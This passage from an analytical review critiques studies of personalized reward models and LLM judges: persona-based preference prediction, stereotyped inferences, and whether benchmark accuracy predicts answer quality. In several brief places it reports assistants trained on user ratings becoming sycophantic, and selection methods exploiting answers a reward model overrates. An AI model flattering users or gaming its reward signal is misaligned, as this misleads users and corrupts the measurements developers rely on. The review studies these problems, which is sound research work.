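| All attributes | 72.7% | 63.4% |

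On OpinionQA, accuracy rises with the amount of information about the person. On PRISM, religion alone was as useful as all nine attributes. Dong and colleagues explain that one of the two AI answers is often so much better that the choice is obvious whoever the person is. That explains the high score without a persona, but not why adding religion raises accuracy by four points while adding the other eight attributes raises it no further. Part of the gain may come from the change in the prompt rather than from knowing the person's religion.

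The size of the gain from adding a persona is also uncertain. Dong and colleagues label the no-persona scores as Command R+'s, but the with-persona scores listed beside them are GPT-4's. If the label is correct, adding a persona raised Command R+'s scores by 3.5 points on PRISM and 4.1 on OpinionQA. If the no-persona scores are actually GPT-4's, it raised GPT-4's scores by 4.3 and 6.0 points.

Most of the accuracy on PRISM doesn't depend on the persona. After Ryan and colleagues removed the pairs their judges found obvious, the judges scored only 54% to 55% on the remaining pairs when given demographics.

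The OpinionQA score lacks an important baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the majority's answer to each question. Dong and colleagues used 15 questions with 200 respondents each. If the average question split 65 to 35, this baseline would score 65%, higher than GPT-4 with the full persona. Without the actual splits, it's hard to tell whether GPT-4 learned anything about individuals or just became better at guessing what most Americans think.

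### Keeping only the confident judgments

Dong and colleagues' remedy is to have the judge rate its certainty from 1 to 100 and to rely on a judgment only when the rating is high. They set the threshold at 80. These are GPT-4's results:

| | Share of judgments with high confidence | Accuracy, high confidence | Accuracy, low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | 46% | 94.2% | 95.0% |
| PRISM | 12% | 90.8% | 70.3% |
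| OpinionQA | 16% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| Empathetic Conversation | 1% | 4 of 4 correct | 58.8% |

On PRISM and OpinionQA, GPT-4 was clearly more accurate when it was confident. GPT-3.5 was not, and on OpinionQA it was slightly less accurate when confident. But the method gives no usable verdict on more than 80% of the items in both datasets.

On OpinionQA, GPT-4 made 480 confident judgments with the full persona and only ten with religion alone, so its confidence seemed to depend on how much information the persona contained. On PRISM, the same change reduced the number only from 120 to 92, and 88% of the 92 were correct. Most of its confidence on PRISM therefore had little to do with the persona. Keeping only confident judgments there selects the pairs in which one answer is better for nearly everyone, the same pairs that Ryan and colleagues tried to remove.

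The threshold could also hide errors about users who are not typical of their group. A judge that knows only someone's occupation will be most confident where people in that occupation usually agree. Its errors in those cases will mostly involve people who differ from their colleagues, and a high average accuracy won't reveal them.

### People given the same persona

Dong and colleagues also asked 30 Americans to predict other people's answers to OpinionQA from the same personas. Three of them judged each of 300 items, and their majority answer was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4, a difference of three items. Individual annotators were right 59.6% of the time.

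This suggests that GPT-4 mainly lacked information rather than skill. It doesn't prove that about 63% is the limit, because crowd workers aren't experts on how different groups answer surveys. A statistical model fitted to thousands of respondents might do better with the same attributes.

Dong and colleagues also report that GPT-4 scored higher than people on high-certainty items, 79.2% to 71.4%. These percentages come from 48 items for GPT-4 and 42 for the annotators, who were not necessarily confident about the same ones. The margin of error on the difference is about 18 points, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4 was better.

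### Results from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole study with newer models, but several later experiments cover parts of it. In Zhang and colleagues' P-GenRM experiments, adding demographics raised o3's accuracy on filtered PRISM pairs by less than one point.

Li and colleagues had five models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, predict whether PRISM participants would prefer a given answer. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of a model's "yes" predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Without a profile or extra training, the models scored between 0.49 and 0.71. After fine-tuning on examples made from user profiles, all five scored between 0.66 and 0.72.

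Those scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that always predicted "yes" would have an F1 of 0.67 if participants preferred half of the answers. The F1 of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 0.701 to 0.676 after training on profiles of real Bluesky users.

The profiles also had little effect on the training labels, which came from a larger language model. That model gave the same label in 87.2% of cases whether it used a real user's profile or an invented one. Li and colleagues attribute this to the conversion of their detailed profiles into PRISM's short list of categories, which lost a lot of information. That probably contributed, but the labels would also match if the better answer was obvious without a profile.

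A related task is to judge whether an answer is consistent with a written persona, regardless of what any real person prefers. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) includes a difficult set in which some answers fit the conversation but are subtly out of character. GPT-5.4 scored 46.6 on it, while a Qwen model that assessed each dimension of the persona separately scored 68.2. These scores use a measure called G-Acc, which isn't comparable to pairwise accuracy. A Llama model scored only 3.9 with a plain prompt. Newer models don't handle even this task reliably, and how a judge is instructed can matter more than which model is used.

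### Why outsiders can agree and still be wrong

Third-person tests often give much higher figures. Li and colleagues added profiles to URS Bench, a set of user questions published in 2024, and used it to evaluate personalized answers. Nine computer science graduate students read a question, a profile and two answers, and chose the more personalized and useful answer. An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the majority 90.14% of the time.

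The students made 419 individual judgments on a smaller number of pairs. The agreement percentage is consistent with 128 matches out of 142 pairs, with about three votes per pair, which would give a margin of error of about five points. Even the low end of that range is far above the 62.3% accuracy with which GPT-4 predicted real people's survey answers.

The two figures measure different things. Li and colleagues asked which answer suited a profile, while Dong and colleagues asked what a person had actually answered. The URS Bench profiles came from Bluesky users who hadn't asked the questions, so the majority's choice couldn't be checked against the choice of someone who had both the profile and the question.

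Outsiders can agree because they make the same assumptions. Suppose a persona seems to favor one of two answers. Let a be the probability that an outsider picks that answer, and t the probability that the actual person prefers it. If the outsiders choose independently, then

probability that two outsiders agree = a² + (1 − a)²

probability that an outsider matches the person = at + (1 − a)(1 − t)

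With a = 0.95 and t = 0.6, two outsiders agree 90.5% of the time, but each matches the person only 59% of the time. The first formula doesn't include t, so agreement among outsiders can't reveal it. Agreement with an LLM judge that shares their assumptions can't reveal it either.

This doesn't fully explain the errors in Dong and colleagues' study, because pairs of annotators there agreed only 59.7% of the time. That is low for a choice between two options, though Dong and colleagues call it reasonably consistent. The personas mostly seem to have suggested no clear answer. The annotators did share some errors, though, because their individual accuracy would imply only 52% agreement if their mistakes were unrelated. Shared assumptions could explain the extra agreement, but so could some questions being easier than others.

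Two features of the URS Bench comparison probably made agreement easier. The answers came from models before and after fine-tuning on profile-based examples. Fine-tuning raised one model, Qwen3-8B, from 5.59 to 7.27 on the judge's ten-point scale, so many pairs may have contained one clearly better answer. The instructions also rewarded visible personalization, which people can recognize without knowing whether the user would want it. Li and colleagues give the example of a fine-tuned model that framed its answer to a question about hazardous incidents around the user's interest in *Barbie* and the anime series *Tamako Market*. A reader could easily see that the answer used the profile, but the user might still find it absurd.

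Even outsiders don't always agree closely with one another. Feng and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.87 between GPT-4.1 and two annotators who followed the same detailed guidelines. In *Puda* (2026), a paper on privacy-preserving personalization, Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings correlated at only 0.45 to 0.53 with the average ratings of eight people. The researchers suggest that the model applied the criteria strictly, while the people relied more on implicit context.

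The eight people's average ratings were reliable, at 0.80 to 0.88 where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.33 to 0.47 for one person's ratings. So noise in the human ratings isn't the main reason for the low correlation. But reliability only means that another eight people would give similar averages, and both groups could be wrong about a particular user in the same way.

### When models fill the gaps with group averages

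A model that has little information about someone may rely on what it associates with similar people. *The Personalization Mirage* measured this in AI assistants rather than reward models. Each assistant received three facts about an invented person, then did a task such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's home. A separate model classified every claim the assistant made about the user. It labeled claims without enough support "stereotyped" if they relied on a group association, such as assuming that a software engineer has a modern apartment, and "fabricated" if they had no basis.

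| Type of persona | Stereotyped claims | Fabricated claims | Total unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits a stereotype | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| Goes against a stereotype | 7.6% | 29.4% | 37.0% |
| Neutral | 12.0% | 31.8% | 43.9% |

Most of the gap between the first two rows is in stereotyped claims. The paper takes the gap as evidence that stereotypes influence what the assistants write.

That's plausible, but it doesn't mean the assistants understood unusual people better. They saw only the three facts, so the difference must come mostly from those facts. For example, one persona is a kindergarten teacher who has just knitted a scarf and lifted 500 pounds. Those details give an assistant plenty to write about and make it less likely to fall back on the usual assumptions about teachers. Someone who was unusual in other ways, but whose three facts were all conventional, might get just as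 many stereotyped claims as anyone else.

The figures also count unsupported claims, whether or not they were true. An assistant that correctly guessed that an engineer had a modern apartment would still have made a stereotyped claim. To find out how often group assumptions lead to wrong predictions, researchers need to compare those predictions with real people's answers.

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer survey questions as members of different groups. They tested whether the models got the direction of the groups' differences right, for example whether older people agree with a statement more often than younger ones. The models were right 57% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers split the human respondents into two halves, the halves agreed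 on the direction 95% of the time, so the differences between groups were real and stable.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how strongly a persona attribute affects a language model's choice between options A and B. They define z as log P(A) − log P(B), and the attribute's effect as the difference in z between two personas that differ only in that attribute. The equivalent for a reward model is the change in the gap between its scores for A and B. If z is 0.2 for a persona with a low tolerance for risk and 1.2 for one with a high tolerance, the effect is 1.0, and the probability of choosing A rises from 55% to 77%.

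The effect almost disappeared when the same fact was part of a long profile. In models not yet trained to follow instructions, it was only 2% to 10% of its original size. At 5%, the probability in the example would rise from 55% to 56%. Zhou and colleagues warn that the cause could be the length of the prompt or the position of the fact, and that such small effects are sensitive to numerical precision. Still, the finding suggests that testing a model with one-line personas may reveal little about how it uses long ones.

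A stronger reaction to personas isn't necessarily better. Zhou and colleagues compared different versions of the same models, and in six of eight comparisons, the version that reacted more strongly to personas matched human survey answers less well. Most of this decline came from overconfidence, and adjusting the models' probabilities removed nearly all of it, but the adjustment couldn't correct errors in the direction of group differences. This supports Hong and colleagues' warning that a model can react to a profile without interpreting it correctly.

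### Reward models and group opinions

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested reward models directly. Elle gave seven of them survey questions with each possible response and converted the scores into a distribution of opinions. The share for response c is

exp(r(c)) / (the sum of exp(r) over all the responses)

Elle then measured how closely this distribution matched the answers of different groups of people. The seven models largely matched the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Their answers were closest to those of people from the American South and people with less formal education. Prompting a model to adopt a group's point of view was not enough to correct the mismatch.

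The comparison between groups is more informative than the absolute match values. On PRISM, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 depending on the model, but some of that variation may come from the scale of the models' reward scores. If one model scores two responses 0.5 points apart and another scores them 5 points apart, the formula gives 62% and 38% for the first model and 99% and 1% for the second, although both rank the responses in the same order. A model with a narrow range of scores will therefore look closer to any population whose opinions are divided.

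Elle found that reward models can favor some groups' opinions by default and that prompting doesn't easily change this. These results don't show how well a reward model predicts which AI answer an individual will prefer. Demir and colleagues measured how race and gender changed a reward model's scores, but not whether those changes matched anyone's preferences.

### Group information against a stated preference

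The argument for using group information is that it's the best evidence available when a profile contains only an occupation, as in the earlier example where 80% of engineers want short answers. This argument requires the model's information about the group to be accurate, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest it often isn't.

The defense also fails when the profile contains better evidence about the individual. Suppose 20% of engineers want detailed answers and 80% want brief ones, and stated preferences match actual ones 90% of the time in both groups. If an engineer has asked for detail, the weight for detail is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the weight for brevity is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The chance that this engineer wants detail is therefore 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%, even though most engineers don't.

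If the stated preference were right only 70% of the time, the same calculation would give 37%, and the group would be the better guide. The two are equally good guides when the stated preference is as reliable as the group's majority, which is 80% here. So accuracy alone could sometimes justify overriding a vague or outdated wish, but it would be much harder to justify overriding a clear wish that applies to the request. Regardless of accuracy, people who say what they want generally expect an assistant to respect it.

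No published reward-model test seems to cover cases where a user's stated preference conflicts with what their group would suggest, though one could exist under a different description. The closest is probably Elle's use of BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. In one item, a Christian man and a Muslim man run from the scene of a bombing. One version adds that the Christian man confessed, then asks who probably planted the bomb. Some reward models, including UltraRM and Starling, usually scored the correct response higher, while others tended to score stereotyped responses higher. But this conflict is between a stereotype and a fact about someone other than the user, so a model could handle it correctly and still ignore the user's stated preference.

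*The Personalization Mirage* cites earlier studies in which language models kept making stereotyped inferences about users even after the users had explicitly disclosed the relevant information. These studies didn't test reward models.

Another approach is to make stereotypes useless by assigning preferences at random. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) do this for invented users with traits, such as enthusiasm, that show in how they write. Enthusiastic users might want persuasive answers in one run and the opposite in another, so an assistant that relies on its assumptions about them will be right in some runs and wrong in others. Spohn and colleagues prove that an assistant that ignores the user's history has an expected score of zero, even if the judge is biased toward certain styles. Each term of the score multiplies the judge's rating by a random preference that averages zero,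 so the bias cancels out over many runs.

Telling a model to act as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information about the user, raised a judge's rating of its personalization from 0.81 to 1.78. This is good reason to worry about the judge's ratings.

The benchmark tests how assistants write, not how reward models rank answers. It also removes only the stereotypes a model already has. In the main experiments, each user has one of ten traits active, in either direction. This makes 20 kinds of user, and all users of the same kind have the same preferences. The methods can train on feedback from 4,000 other users in the same run, so a system can succeed by learning a new rule about a group. There are no users whose preferences differ from their group's to reveal this.

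A reward model test of the conflict would be fairly easy to build from the engineers and teachers example. The tester would write a short and a detailed answer to the same request, both correct, and have the reward model rank them for three engineers: one whose profile states no preference, one who asks for short answers and one who asks for detail. Relying on occupation is fair for the first engineer but wrong for the third. If a model ranked the answers correctly 95% of the time when the stated preference matched the occupation but only 60% of the time when it didn't, the 35-point gap would measure how far occupation overrides the stated preference. The test should include long profiles as well as one-line ones, since a stated preference may have much less effect when it is one sentence among many.

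## Whether a better score gives users better answers

A reward model's benchmark score matters to users only if the model leads an assistant to write better answers. A benchmark tests the reward model on answers chosen in advance, usually two per request. In use, the reward model judges whatever the assistant writes, and its mistakes affect what the user reads.

### Three ways to use a reward model

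Best-of-N sampling is the simplest, but having the assistant write N drafts makes writing N times as expensive.

In reward-guided decoding, the reward model steers a single answer as the assistant writes it. At each step, the assistant proposes several likely next tokens (words or parts of words), and the system adds the one with the highest value of

log P(token) + w × r(text so far plus the token)

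where P is the assistant's own probability and w sets the reward model's influence. Suppose an assistant has written "Yes" for a user who likes brevity, and could either stop or go on with "because". The log-probabilities are −1.2 for stopping and −0.5 for going on, and the rewards are 1.1 and 0.2. With w = 1, the totals are −0.1 and −0.3, so the answer stops. With w = 0.5, they are −0.65 and −0.40, so it continues.

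The third use is reinforcement learning, often with a method called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Developers reward the assistant (the "policy") for high-scoring answers and usually penalize it for drifting far from its original behavior. Training needs a huge number of scores, and *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) notes that a powerful general model is too expensive to use for producing them. The best LLM judges on a benchmark may therefore be impractical as reward models.

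All three methods look for the highest score, so they also find the answers that the reward model overrates most. Suppose one draft in 20 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every unflawed draft, and the model ranks all other drafts perfectly. It would still rank about 90% of random pairs correctly. But 16 drafts include at least one flawed draft 56% of the time, and Best-of-16 would then pick a flawed one.

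Studies of general reward models have found that accuracy is only loosely related to the quality of the resulting assistant. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive correlation, and reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different assistants. In PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, six reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 59.9 to 68.7 produced assistants that averaged between 59.5 and 60.4 on other tasks. Reward models built from a different base model than the assistant, or trained on unfamiliar prompts, did well on the benchmark and in Best-of-N but worse in PPO.

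### Six reward models and one small assistant

Ma and colleagues tested whether scores on Personalized RewardBench predict results better than this. They used six reward models that output numbers and a small assistant, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, so that any improvement would come from the reward model rather than the assistant's own ability. A larger Qwen model then judged the answers against each asker's rubric aspects.

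The table gives benchmark accuracy over all pairs and the judge's average score over the three domains, with ranks in brackets.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 71.4% (1) | 0.226 (1) | 0.333 (1) |
| Skywork-V2, 8 billion parameters | 68.8% (2) | 0.187 (5) | 0.142 (4) |
| Skywork-V2, 3 billion | 67.3% (3) | 0.190 (4) | 0.093 (5) |
| Skywork-V2, 1 billion | 67.3% (4) | 0.190 (3) | 0.165 (3) |
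| InternLM2-20B | 66.1% (5) | 0.179 (6) | 0.077 (6) |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.9% (6) | 0.219 (2) | 0.329 (2) |
| None (the assistant alone) | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |

The reward model that scored highest on the benchmark also performed best in use. But InternLM2-1.8B, which came last on the benchmark by 11 points, came second in both experiments and almost tied for first in PPO. This may be partly because the benchmark limited answers to 100 words, whereas in use a reward model that favors long answers might do well because they cover more of the criteria.

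Ma and colleagues measure agreement between the rankings with Spearman's correlation. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

This gives 0.257 for Best-of-16 and 0.371 for PPO. Both parts of PersonalRewardBench scored lower. The Chatbot Arena part scored 0.086 for Best-of-16 and 0.029 for PPO, and the PRISM part scored 0.086 and 0.143.

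With six models, even a correlation of 0.371 is weak evidence, because two random rankings would agree at least that well about a quarter of the time and would reach 0.257 about a third of the time. The published correlations also depend on averaging accuracy over the three domains. If accuracy is instead averaged over all pairs, as in the table, the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model moves ahead of the 1-billion-parameter model by one correct pair out of 2,830, and the correlations fall to 0.20 and 0.26.

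InternLM2-1.8B accounts for most of the weakness in the published correlations, which would be 0.70 and 0.90 without it. Those figures are encouraging, but there's no good reason to leave the model out, and correlations that change so much with one model can't settle whether a better score gives users better answers.

Scores on another measure, NDCG, look much better, at 0.918 and 0.927, but NDCG gives most of its weight to the top of the list. With six models and Ma and colleagues' formula, a ranking that put the right model first and the other five in reverse order would still score 0.90.

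### Whether the benchmark is a "faithful predictor"

Ma and colleagues call accuracy on their benchmark a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer an assistant. They argue that the rankings are statistically robust because the 95% margin of error for each model's accuracy in each domain is only about three points.

Those margins show how much an accuracy might change with different test questions, not how much the correlation might change with different reward models. All six models came from only two families. The margins are also too wide to establish the benchmark ranking. In arts and lifestyle, the intervals for the top five models all overlap. Only InternLM2-1.8B is clearly separated from the rest in every domain, and its benchmark rank was the furthest from its rank in use.

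The comparison with PersonalRewardBench also gives Ma and colleagues' benchmark an advantage. The assistant answered questions from their benchmark, and the judge used the same criteria that Gemini-3-Flash had used to write the benchmark's answers. PersonalRewardBench has different questions and takes its labels from users' choices. Because Ma and colleagues' labels share the judge's criteria, their benchmark should predict the judge's assessments better, whether or not the people asking would have liked the answers.

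Ma and colleagues defend the judge by showing that it agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. But in those pairs, the preferred answer was written to meet the criteria and the rejected one to avoid them. The judge's task in the experiment was much harder because the drafts all came from one weak assistant. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge gave the benchmark's rejected answers an average of 0.39. If the experiment used the same scale, even the best assistant, at 0.333, scored lower than those rejected answers.

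The PPO ranking may also partly reflect which training runs happened to go wrong. The assistant trained with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 0.361 on lifestyle questions but 0.022 on society questions, where the untrained assistant scored 0.138. Two of the six reward models produced assistants that were worse on average than the untrained one. Ma and colleagues had set the penalty for drifting from the original model to zero, which makes such collapses more likely. Repeating each run would show how much the ranking depends on chance.

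Finally, the reward models apparently had no user profile in these experiments, as in the main benchmark comparison, so the results can't show whether a reward model that makes better use of a profile leads to answers that suit the user better. At best, they show that a better general reward model helps an assistant meet more of an asker's criteria.

### Accuracy during decoding

In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested personalized reward models using reward-guided decoding. They argue that this method is the only practical option for large numbers of users, since reinforcement learning for each user takes too much compute and Best-of-N is too slow.

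Reward models are trained on complete answers, but guided decoding uses them to score unfinished ones and combines their scores with the assistant's own log-probabilities. Rezk and colleagues therefore introduce policy accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which this combined score is higher for the preferred answer. Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 0.2 higher, but the assistant's log-probability is 0.5 higher for the rejected one. The reward model has ranked the pair correctly, but the pair counts as a failure for policy accuracy if the two are weighted equally (w = 1).

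Kendall's correlation between reward model accuracy and policy accuracy is the share of pairs of methods that both measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, it was 0.31 for the smallest assistant and 0.08 and 0.09 for the two larger ones. At 0.08, the method with the more accurate reward model has the higher policy accuracy only 54% of the time.

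One method, LoRE, had a policy accuracy of 81%, close to its reward-model accuracy of 82.6%. It learns a few shared reward functions and a mixture of them for each user. Another method had a reward-model accuracy of 76.8% but a policy accuracy of 50% to 55%, below the 62% to 65% obtained from the assistant's own probabilities.

These correlations are based on little more data than Ma and colleagues' are. The TL;DR comparison gives both figures for eight methods. The correlations calculated from those methods' average scores are 0.21 for the smallest assistant and −0.14 for the others. These differ from the published correlations, which probably count repeated runs separately.

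On PRISM, the correlations were 0.17 to 0.29, and the reward model with no information about users was the most accurate, at 77.9%. Rezk and colleagues point to a "complete ranking inversion" because VPL had the highest policy accuracy even though its reward-model accuracy was almost 10 points below the unpersonalized model's. But VPL's lead over that model in policy accuracy was only one or two points with the two smaller assistants, and it was slightly behind with the two larger ones. The percentages are consistent with a test of 139 pairs, which would have a margin of error of about eight points.

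### Comparing answers with what users wrote

Policy accuracy still doesn't show what an assistant will write. To measure that, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from the abstracts and titles of researchers' papers. The assistant writes a title for each abstract, and a program compares it with the real one. The scoring uses no reward model or LLM judge.

The main measure is ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. If the real title is "Fast Graph Search with Sparse Indexes" and the assistant writes "Sparse Indexes for Graph Search", they share four of the assistant's five words and four of the real title's six. ROUGE-1 is usually the harmonic mean of these two fractions, which here is 73 out of 100.

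Each preference pair consists of the author's title and the title of a similar paper by someone else. Rezk and colleagues used human-written titles for the rejected option because simple classifiers could recognize machine-written ones.

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy, 7B assistant | ROUGE-1, 0.5B assistant | ROUGE-1, 7B assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant alone | – | – | 40.3 | 45.5 |
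| Unpersonalized reward model | 85.0% | 69.1% | 41.4 | 46.0 |
| Unpersonalized, averaging over tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 31.4 | 38.9 |
| LoRE | 65.6% | 71.0% | 41.4 | 46.0 |
| A small network for each user (MPU-Avg) | 67.3% | 64.0% | 41.4 | 45.9 |
| The author's similar past titles in the prompt | – | – | 40.0 | 48.9 |

A reward model can rank responses well without helping an assistant write better ones, and the clearest example is the reward model that averages over tokens. It had the highest policy accuracy in the table, but guiding generation with it produced much worse titles than using no reward model. Across all the methods, reward-model accuracy correlated slightly negatively with ROUGE-1 for every size of assistant, from −0.11 to −0.15.

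The best reward models added one or two points with the two smaller assistants. With the two larger ones, retrieving the most similar examples of the author's earlier work and putting them in the prompt beat the best reward model by 1.7 points (3 billion parameters) and 2.9 points (7 billion). The paper's summary slightly overstates this gap as "3–5" points. Some of the benefit may not come from personalization, since anyone's titles would show the assistant what a paper title looks like.

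Rezk and colleagues also had each reward model score the answers it had guided. With the 7B assistant, one reward model scored its guided answers above the unguided ones 99.8% of the time, although the guided answers had a slightly lower ROUGE-1. A developer who measured success this way would see an almost perfect result even though the titles had not improved.

Pref-LaMP's accuracy scores may be a poor measure of personalization, which is a reason to be careful about the conclusion that reward-model accuracy is useless for choosing a method. Each rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a reward model can reject it by checking which title fits the abstract, without knowing anything about the author. This probably explains why unpersonalized models scored 85%.

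Three of the reward models in the table, with accuracies from 65.6% to 85.0%, also gave ROUGE-1 scores within 0.05 points of each other at all four sizes. Scores this close would be surprising if three such different models had each influenced the writing. Perhaps the reward had so little effect that the assistant chose nearly the same words each time. Running the experiment with random rewards would test this.

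### Similar correlations and opposite conclusions

The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Converted to Kendall's tau, Ma and colleagues' correlations are 0.20 for Best-of-16 and 0.33 for PPO, while Rezk and colleagues' TL;DR correlations range from 0.08 to 0.31. Ma and colleagues consider theirs a success because the results for PersonalRewardBench are near zero, whereas Rezk and colleagues consider theirs a failure because a developer could not rely on them. Rezk and colleagues' standard is more useful for choosing a reward model, and neither set of correlations is high enough to meet it.

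The methods could still produce real differences. Best-of-N needs only a good ranking of finished answers, which is close to what a benchmark tests, whereas guided decoding depends on hundreds of judgments of unfinished text. The experiments also measure different outcomes, one by how many of the asker's criteria an answer covers and the other by how many words a title shares with the author's. An answer could score well in wording the asker would never use, as could a title the author wouldn't pick. It would help to run the same reward models through both kinds of experiment.

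### Answers rated by real users

Neither study asked users what they thought of the answers. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, did, by bringing back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries two years after the original study. Each person talked with four versions of an assistant side by side, without knowing which was which:

- Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, unchanged
- the same model fine-tuned on all participants' choices together
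- the same model fine-tuned on those choices with a learned code for each participant
- an 8- or 70-billion-parameter Llama with the participant's demographics, or a fuller profile, in the prompt

The fine-tuned versions learned directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Each participant's code is a weighted mixture of ten shared components, much like PAL's mixture of prototypes.

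| Version | Share of opening answers chosen as best | Rating compared with the unchanged model (0–100 scale) | Average length of opening answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 | 355 characters |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's choices | 28.5% | +4.3 | 355 characters |
| Unchanged | 22.0% | 0 | 306 characters |
| Profile in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 characters |

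Three quarters of the improvement in ratings came from training on everyone's choices, and the personal code added only about 1.5 points. This fits Ryan and colleagues' results on the same dataset, where a reward model with no profile predicted PRISM users' choices about as well as one with a persona. On PRISM, at least, adding personal information came with only small gains in both prediction accuracy and user ratings. Giving some participants another person's code would show whether the 1.5 points depended on the code being their own.

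Profiles in the prompt may have done poorly here, even though Rezk and colleagues found that prompting works best, because the two studies prompted with different information. Rezk and colleagues used examples of the author's own work, while Kirk and colleagues used descriptions of the person. Ryan and colleagues also found that examples usually helped more than a persona. Answer length also affected the result. Each additional 100 characters in an opening answer raised by 57% the odds that a participant would choose it, and adjusting for length removed much of the penalty for prompting. Kirk and colleagues also caution that their prompts were not optimized and that larger models would probably use profiles better.

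Higher ratings don't necessarily mean better answers, either. Fine-tuning made the assistant more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to responses with these traits, even after adjustment for length. A reward model that predicted these ratings perfectly would train an assistant to flatter people, and the problem wouldn't show up in the model's accuracy score.

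Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. Given the participant's four conversations, it identified their favorite version 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favorite 68.8% of the time. Yet GPT-4o's overall scores for the four versions correlated at 0.99 with those from the participants. An LLM judge can therefore be fairly good at finding the assistant people like best on average but poor at finding the one a particular person likes best. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

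In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) studied whether visible personalization improves answers. Five recent models answered requests with and without facts about a real user that human annotators had judged relevant. Three annotators then compared the answers and rated 54.6% of the personalized ones as equal to or worse than the generic ones. The annotators were rating on behalf of other people, who might have judged the answers differently.

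Every LLM judge rated the personalized answers higher than the annotators did. Several judges gave higher scores to answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", while the annotators hardly cared. The models that mentioned such facts most often in their own answers also tended to reward them most as judges. If a developer trained a reward model on these judges' ratings, an assistant trained with it would probably learn to recite the user's profile.

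Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on the human ratings instead, but the models' scores correlated with the annotators' ratings at only about 0.3, which they rightly consider far from reliable. However, the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325, so the models predicted a rating roughly as well as another annotator would. Better models might not score much higher with third-person labels this noisy.

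No published study seems to have compared a personalized reward model's benchmark score with the same users' opinions of the answers it helps produce. PRISM-X has nearly everything such a study needs. Researchers could take reward models with different accuracies on PRISM, use each to choose among drafts for returning participants, and ask those participants to rate the chosen drafts blind. They would need many more than six reward models for the correlation between accuracy and ratings to mean much.
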